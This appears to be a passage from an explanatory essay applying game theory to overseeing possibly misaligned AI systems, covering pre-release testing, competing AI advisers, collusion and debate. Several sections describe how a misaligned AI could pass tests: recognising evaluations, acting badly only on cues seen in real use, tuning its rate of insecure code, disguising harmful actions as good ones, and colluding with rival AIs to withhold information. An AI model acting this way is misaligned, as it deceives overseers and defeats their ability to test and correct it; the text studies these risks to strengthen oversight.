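| Behaviour of a misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes every test | Probability that an assistant is misaligned after passing | Insecure programs in 10,000 uses if it is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code 1% of the time, always | 0.004% | less than 1 in 20,000 | 100 |
| Can tell tests from real use | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
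| Can't tell them apart, and chooses its rate of insecure code to suit its aims | 37% | 27% | 10 |

If the assistant's conduct is fixed, as in the first row, a clean run has a likelihood ratio of about 23,000. In the second row, the aligned and misaligned assistants pool during testing, so the ratio is 1 and the company learns nothing about the assistant's values.

In the third row, the assistant has to write insecure code at the same rate in tests and in real use. At a rate of 1 in 100, it almost never passes the tests. At 1 in 10,000, it passes 90% of the time but then writes only one insecure program on average. Its best rate is about 1 in 1,000, which gives it a 37% chance of passing and an average of 10 insecure programs if it does. A clean run then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7.

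More tests don't raise that ratio. With 10,000 tests, a misaligned assistant would write an insecure program about once in 10,000 uses instead of ten times, and would still pass 37% of the time. The company would be no surer of the assistant's values than with fewer tests, so testing in this case mainly limits what a misaligned AI does.

This calculation assumes that the misaligned assistant is indifferent between behaving well in real use and never being released. If it gained even 0.2% as much from writing a secure program as from an insecure one, then with 1,000 tests it would do best never to write insecure code. Every assistant would pass, so the company would learn nothing about an assistant's type from the test but would get secure code from both types.

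### Tests that look like the real task

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies the opposite case, where behaving well hurts a misaligned AI. The AI gains R from acting badly in real use, loses 1 from acting well, and gets 0 if the overseer doesn't release it. It can't distinguish tests from the real task, and it doesn't remember earlier tests, which game theorists call *imperfect recall*. The overseer could create imperfect recall by running many copies of the AI, each with the same memory.

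Suppose she releases the AI only if it acts well in all N tests. If a misaligned AI acts well with probability γ each time, it passes with probability γᴺ and then expects R(1 − γ) − γ. Its expected payoff is highest when

γ = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

This probability rises with the number of tests but never reaches R/(R + 1), because beyond that point the AI would rather not be released. More tests therefore make a misaligned AI increasingly likely to reveal itself, while an aligned AI always passes.

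| Number of tests | Misaligned AIs that pass if R = 1 | If R = 9 | If R = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 45% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 24% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 13% | 35% |
| 100 | almost none | 0.001% | 14% |
| 1,000 | almost none | almost none | 0.002% |

Suppose 30% of AIs are aligned, R is 9, and a bad action harms the overseer nine times as much as a good one benefits her, so she needs to be 90% sure that the AI will act well. Five tests are enough. After five clean results, she is 64% sure that the AI is aligned. A misaligned AI that passed would still act well 75% of the time, so the overall chance that the AI acts well is 91%.

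Chen and colleagues call the first benefit *screening*, because the tests catch misaligned AIs, and the second *disciplining*, because a misaligned AI that gets through has to behave well fairly often. When the overseer's losses are smaller, she may prefer to rely on discipline. Suppose good and bad actions matter equally to her and R is still 9. If she caught every misaligned AI and released only the aligned 30%, she would gain 0.3 on average. If she instead committed to releasing any AI that acted well in slightly less than 90% of a very large number of tests, misaligned AIs would act well about 90% of the time, almost all would pass, and she would gain about 0.86. She would be better off than if she had known the AI's values, even though her approval would be almost uninformative about them.

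### When she can't commit to the test

The overseer can get 0.86 only if she keeps her word. Once a misaligned AI is behaving well 90% of the time, she would want to release it even after a poor test record. If it expected that, it would stop behaving well. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment she can do no better than perfect screening, which gives her 0.3 in this example. Screening doesn't depend on commitment, because she would want to refuse an AI that has revealed harmful aims anyway.

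An AI that remembers all its past tasks could also be unsure whether a task is real if the overseer chose the number of tests at random. Suppose she draws a number from 0 to 99, each equally likely, and releases the AI after it passes that many tests. A misaligned AI does best by acting badly on its first task, which is a test 99% of the time, so she catches nearly all misaligned AIs.

This plan fails without commitment. When she draws 0, she has to release an AI she has never tested, although she thinks it is 70% likely to be misaligned. If she would refuse, the AI can infer that its first task is a test. The same reasoning applies at every later point where a misaligned AI would be certain to act badly. Chen and colleagues prove that, without commitment, testing an AI that remembers everything never leaves the overseer better off than deciding from her prior alone.

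### How far the test results extend to real systems

Screening can work even if the AI can partly tell real tasks from tests. Chen and colleagues show that, with enough tests, it works if every clue the AI could receive in real use also appears in testing with at least some minimum probability. The clues can make the AI think real use is likely, as long as they never make it certain.

Kovařík and colleagues show how the result fails without that condition. If certain observations occur only in real use and are common enough there, a misaligned AI can behave well in every test and still act badly later. More tests then add no evidence, so a developer can't assume that a longer run of clean tests is stronger evidence. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) likewise treats pre-release testing as resting on the assumption that the AI can't distinguish testing from real use.

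The assumption is already doubtful for some models. Kovařík and colleagues cite cases in which deployed language models correctly recognised that they were being evaluated. In 2025 they described models' scores on benchmarks of this ability as "non-trivial but also not particularly impressive" and expected them to improve. They also expect AI to help evaluators build more realistic tests, and leave open whether the tests will improve faster than models' ability to recognise them.

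The models also assume that the overseer recognises bad conduct when she sees it. Kovařík and colleagues add a third option for a misaligned AI, an action that serves its aims but looks like good conduct to the evaluator. A misaligned AI would then never act well, but would choose between the disguised action and an open violation, and only the violation could make it fail a test. If it always chose the disguised action, a clean run would again have a likelihood ratio of 1.

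Chen and colleagues conclude that their scheme suits tasks that the overseer can simulate convincingly and grade, and that have real consequences only after release. A mathematical proof is easy to grade, but long-term planning may not be. They also note that repeatedly running an AI with altered memories could be unethical if AI systems turn out to have interests.

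## When several AIs with different aims inform the overseer

An overseer who can't simulate a task well enough to test an AI on it could ask a second AI about the same plan. Suppose both AIs know whether each plan is good. The *advocate* gains from every approval, like the AI in the running example, and the *critic* gains from every rejection. Both commit to disclosure policies that the overseer knows, and she reads both messages before she decides.

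### Why a rival reveals what the first AI hides

On its own, the advocate would recommend 30 good plans and 30 bad ones, and she would approve all 60. With the critic present, no message can leave her uncertain for long:

- If her belief that a plan is good is above 0 but below 0.5, she rejects it. The advocate would gain by revealing which of these plans are good.
- If her belief is at least 0.5 but below 1, she approves. The critic would gain by revealing which of these plans are bad.

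In equilibrium, the overseer therefore learns the truth about every plan and approves exactly the 30 good ones, although neither AI cares whether a plan is good.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, prove the general rule that a belief can arise in equilibrium only if no sender would gain by revealing more at that belief. On the earlier graph, this means each sender's payoff at that belief must lie on the concave envelope of that sender's payoff curve. The rule also shows when a second AI doesn't help.

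If both AIs gain from approval, the policy that gets 60 plans approved is still an equilibrium. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, because neither AI can hide what the other reveals, but both AIs prefer the first.

Opposed aims aren't always enough to ensure that the AIs inform the overseer, either. Suppose she divides a computing budget between two AIs' projects and gives each a share equal to her belief that its project is the better one. If each AI's payoff is its share, revealing information doesn't change the share each AI expects to get, so both staying silent is an equilibrium.

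The AIs must also take each other into account. If the advocate and the critic each acted as if it were the overseer's only adviser, the advocate would recommend its usual 60 plans and the critic would say nothing, because the overseer rejects plans by default. She would be right 70% of the time. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* gives a similar example with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who ignore each other. The judge is right in two thirds of cases, the same as if she convicted everyone.

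### When competition reveals at least as much as collusion

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) compares competing senders with senders who collude to maximise their combined payoff. It calls a setting *Blackwell-connected* if each sender, whatever the others reveal, can produce on its own any more informative result that all of them could produce together. These are exactly the settings in which collusion can never be more informative than competition, whatever the senders want.

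In a Blackwell-connected setting, colluding senders can't reveal more than competing senders do in equilibrium. If they did, at least one sender would prefer the more informative result and could bring it about alone, so the competing senders wouldn't be in equilibrium.

In the paper's example of a setting without this property, two companies each sell a drug that has a 0.2 chance of being highly effective. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if they are more than 50% sure that it is highly effective. Each company can reveal its own drug's effectiveness or say nothing. The table gives the companies' shares of all consumers.

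| | Company 2 says nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 says nothing | 25% and 25% | 40% and 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

Whatever its rival does, each company sells more by saying nothing, so competition leaves consumers uninformed. If the companies colluded, both would reveal information. Competition can also produce full disclosure if each company can test the other's drug. An overseer comparing two AIs' plans should therefore let each AI examine the other's plan as well as its own.

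Two assumptions in this work matter for AI. The first is that the senders move at the same time. If they take turns, each may stay quiet to avoid provoking further disclosures. The second is that the receiver absorbs everything effortlessly, so no sender can bury a rival's point under useless messages. A real overseer can't absorb everything, so she should give rival AIs the same limited space.

### When neither AI can prove anything

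If the advocate and the critic can say anything at no cost, their rivalry gives the overseer nothing:

1. For each pair of messages, her decision rule gives some chance of approval.
2. The advocate tries to raise that chance and the critic tries to lower it, whether the plan is good or bad. They therefore play the same *zero-sum* game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, for every plan.
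3. Every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives the players the same payoffs. Good and bad plans therefore have the same chance of approval, and if she approves any, the likelihood ratio is 1.

This changes when senders can offer verifiable evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 1986 result by Milgrom and Roberts that full disclosure is then the only equilibrium if, in every state, at least one sender wants that state known.

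Costless messages can still help when the AIs partly share the overseer's aims. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan add a second expert to Crawford and Sobel's game. Both experts know the right number, and one speaks after hearing the other. If both want a higher number than the receiver does, consulting both is never better than consulting the less biased one alone. If one wants a higher number and the other a lower one, consulting both always helps, and allowing a rebuttal can lead them to disclose everything they know.

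Questioning two AIs separately could help even if they lean the same way. Suppose the right share of scheduling to automate is 0.40, both AIs prefer 0.45, and the overseer adopts the lower of their two reports. If one AI reports 0.40, the other gains nothing by reporting 0.45 and loses by reporting 0.35, so honest reports are an equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile because neither AI loses anything by reporting 0.45, and both gain if they both report it.

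The overseer has another way to use two biased advisers when her decision has several parts. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, Battaglini showed in 2002 that two senders can generally reveal everything when the uncertainty has more than one dimension. Suppose a hospital must choose how much scheduling to automate and how many nurses to hire. One AI wants too much automation but agrees with the overseer about nurses, and the other wants too many nurses but agrees with her about automation. If she asks each AI only about the matter on which it agrees with her, neither gains by lying. If both AIs had the same bias, she would have no honest source on the matter where they disagree with her.

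### When a mix of the AIs' aims matches the user's

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina et al., revised February 2026) examines when a user can do as well with several misaligned AIs as with one aligned AI. The condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' payoffs, plus a constant, is within a small error ε of the user's payoff for every action she could take and every state of the world. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Geometrically, her payoff function must lie close to the *convex hull* of the AIs' payoff functions, the set of all their weighted averages.

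The paper's example is a doctor who consults AIs from competing drug companies. Each AI prefers better treatment but also prefers its own company's drug. Suppose there are two companies, X and Y. The right drug is worth 1 to the doctor and to both AIs, and each AI gains an extra 2 when she prescribes its company's drug.

| Drug the patient needs | Drug prescribed | Doctor's payoff | X's AI | Y's AI | Average of the AIs, minus 1 |
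|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| X | Y | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Y | X | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | Y | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Each AI wants its own drug prescribed to every patient. But one of the two always gets the extra 2, so their average payoff is always the doctor's payoff plus 1, and the condition holds exactly.

Suppose that 50 of 100 patients need each drug, and that the doctor learns nothing and prescribes X to all of them. Y's AI earns 50. If it revealed which drug each patient needs, it would earn 200, so her ignorance can't last. The general proof works the same way:

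1. If any one AI told the doctor everything, she would make the best decisions, whichever AI it was.
2. In equilibrium, no AI gains by doing this.
3. The weighted average of the AIs' payoffs is therefore at least as high in equilibrium as under full disclosure.
4. That average follows the doctor's payoff to within ε, so her equilibrium payoff is at most 2ε below what full disclosure would give her.

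### Three versions of the guarantee

The paper proves a guarantee of this kind in three settings. In all of them, the AIs commit to conversation rules and reach an equilibrium with each other.

The full-learning case assumes that the user knows the AIs' rules, talks to all of them and reasons perfectly. It also assumes that a single aligned AI could teach her the best action given everything she and the AIs know, which is possible if its messages can hold all the facts. In every equilibrium, she then comes within 2ε of what the aligned AI would give her.

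**Noisy choices.** Here the user honestly reports her estimate of each action's value in every round of conversation, then usually picks the action she rates highest. Her chance of choosing an action is proportional to e^(λ × estimated value). If λ = 10 and she values two actions at 0.6 and 0.4, she picks the better one 88% of the time. An aligned AI only has to teach her roughly what each action is worth. The result requires that her information and the AIs' overlap, so that each is less useful to someone who already has the other.

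She loses up to 2ε as before, up to 0.07 from her noisy choices in a two-action case with λ = 10, and more because her estimates are imperfect. The paper's bound on this last loss falls very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With two actions, it stays above 1, the whole range of possible payoffs, until the conversation has lasted more than a billion rounds. She might learn much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

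**Choosing one AI.** The user evaluates every AI, then works only with the one that gives her the highest expected payoff. This version needs no assumption about how much she could learn. If she were more than 2ε worse off than with an aligned AI, any AI could get her to choose it by offering the aligned AI's rule, and averaging the AIs' payoffs shows that at least one would gain by doing so. But she has to predict each AI's performance accurately, and an AI that recognises an evaluation may behave differently afterwards.

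Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, study a similar contest between experts who may be biased or unbiased. According to *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition can force full disclosure there too, but for a different reason: each expert knows that any of its rivals might be unbiased.

### How well the condition fits the data

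Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of AIs matches a user better than any single AI does. For ethical judgements, GPT-4.1-mini rated 1,000 scenarios under one prompt, which stood in for the user, and under 100 rephrasings of it, which stood in for the AIs. For films, human viewers' average ratings stood in for the user. For opinion polls, the users were individual Americans who had answered a survey.

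| Test | AIs | Error of the best weighted average, compared with the best single AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical judgements | 100 versions of one prompt | 52% lower |
| Film ratings | 100 versions of one prompt | 71% lower |
| Opinion polls | 9 language models | generally lower |

The weights matter. On films, a simple average of all the AIs did worse than the best single one.

These tests only partly support the condition. The figures are mean squared errors, while ε in the theorem is the largest error over all actions and states. An average error can halve while the error on one important decision stays large. The ethics test also used the same model, under different prompts, for the user and the AIs, so any bias built into that model would not show up as a mismatch between them.

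The paper also reports equilibria for three tables of payoffs, two synthetic and one from film ratings, with up to five or six AIs competing to be chosen by one user. The user's payoff in her worst equilibrium never fell below the theoretical lower bound, though it sometimes equalled it. In most cases, adding a second AI raised her payoff significantly. When the AIs took turns improving their offers, she did better than in her worst equilibrium in about a quarter of the film groups. These were calculations on small tables, so they don't show that language models would compete in this way.

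### What could break the guarantee

A weighted average cancels biases that point in different directions, but not a bias that all the AIs share. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients need drug X, 40 need Y and 20 need neither, and that each AI gains an extra 2 whenever the doctor prescribes any drug. For a patient who needs neither, each AI then earns 2 if she prescribes its rival's drug and only 1 if she prescribes nothing. In one equilibrium, the AIs recommend the right drug for the 80 patients who need one and split the other 20 between X and Y. The doctor then prescribes correctly for those 80, but she can't tell which patients need no drug, so she prescribes one to the other 20 as well.

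**Collusion.** In the original example, the two AIs could collude without harm because their combined payoff rises and falls with the doctor's. Now suppose X's AI gains 8 from its own drug and Y's still gains 2. The condition still holds, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so competition still informs the doctor. But if the companies agreed to maximise their combined payoff, they would want every patient to get X, because a patient who needs Y earns them 8 in total if given X and 4 if given Y. If 55 patients in 100 needed X, the AIs could say nothing and the doctor would prescribe X to all 100.

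**Finding an equilibrium.** The guarantee covers only equilibria in which no AI could gain by any change of policy, however large. In *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove that finding one sender's best policy against the others is NP-hard, even with two senders, and that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general. This means that neither problem is likely to have a fast method that works in every case.

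They then used a neural network to search 1,250 randomly generated games for *local* equilibria, in which no sender gains from a small change to its policy. The equilibria it found were typically better for every sender than full disclosure. Collina and colleagues' condition need not hold in these games, so the result doesn't contradict their theorem. But their proof relies on an AI being willing to switch directly to full disclosure, and AIs that adjust their policies gradually might never make that switch.

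The model treats a deployed AI's fixed weights as a commitment. Collina and colleagues note that cheap talk may become the better model as AI systems keep more memory and adapt over time. Under cheap talk, an overseer who consulted a pure advocate and a pure critic would learn nothing unless she could check some of what they told her.

### Debate as the zero-sum case

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* as a method for overseeing AI. Two AIs take turns arguing about a question, and a human judge picks the winner. Each AI aims only to win, so their interests are exactly opposed. The proposal depends on the judge being able to check something, and on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

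Suppose the summary of a bad plan always contains one false claim among 20, and the overseer has time to check one claim. If she picks a claim at random, she finds the false one 5% of the time, so a plan that survives her check gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05 in favor of the plan being good. If a rival AI tells her which claim is false, she can check it and reject the plan. The rival could also say that a true claim is false, but her check would show that the claim is true.

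This fails if the rival can't point to a specific false claim. An AI might spread an error across so many steps that its rival knows the conclusion is wrong but can't show where. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate that aims to avoid such obfuscation. They analyze theoretically which questions an honest AI can win debates on with limited computation, when the judge relies on a limited number of human judgements.

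In the most recent measurements, debate helped human judges modestly. Carro and colleagues found that judges were right 57.6% of the time after debates, which implies a likelihood ratio of 57.6/42.4, or about 1.36, compared with about 1 after a single adviser. A ratio of 1.36 would raise a probability of 0.3 only to 0.37. The most confident judges were right 75% of the time, which gives a ratio of 3 and would raise 0.3 to 0.56.

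The size of the benefit seems to depend on whether the rival can find errors that the judge would miss, as it did in Elasky and colleagues' tests of AI critics.

### What approval after competing advice shows

A single committed AI supplies only as much evidence as the overseer's threshold requires, but a rival can supply more. Suppose one AI, the advocate, recommends every plan, and another, the critic, exposes a share q of the bad plans by pointing to flaws that the overseer can check. Good plans have no such flaws. If the critic finds nothing, the likelihood ratio in favor of the plan being good is 1/(1 − q).

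| Bad plans the critic exposes | Likelihood ratio if it finds nothing | Probability that the plan is then good |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 30% |
| 50% | 2 | 46% |
| 80% | 5 | 68% |
| 95% | 20 | 90% |

As with her own checks, the overseer needs the critic to expose at least 4 in 7 bad plans before she approves the plans it doesn't flag. She can estimate q by giving the critic plans with flaws she already knows about.

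A second critic may help the overseer a lot or not at all. If two critics each expose half of the bad plans, independently of each other, together they expose 75%, and the probability that a surviving plan is good rises to 63%. If both miss the same half, that probability stays at 46%. Critics built on the same model are more likely to miss the same flaws, so the overseer gains more from different critics than from many copies of one.

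She learns much less about the AIs' values from competing advice. When the advocate and the critic reveal everything, both send the messages an aligned AI would send, even though the advocate wants her to approve every plan and the critic wants her to reject every plan. Her approvals are then perfect evidence about the plans but no evidence about either AI's aims. If she later relied on the advocate alone, she couldn't infer from its record alongside the critic how it would report.
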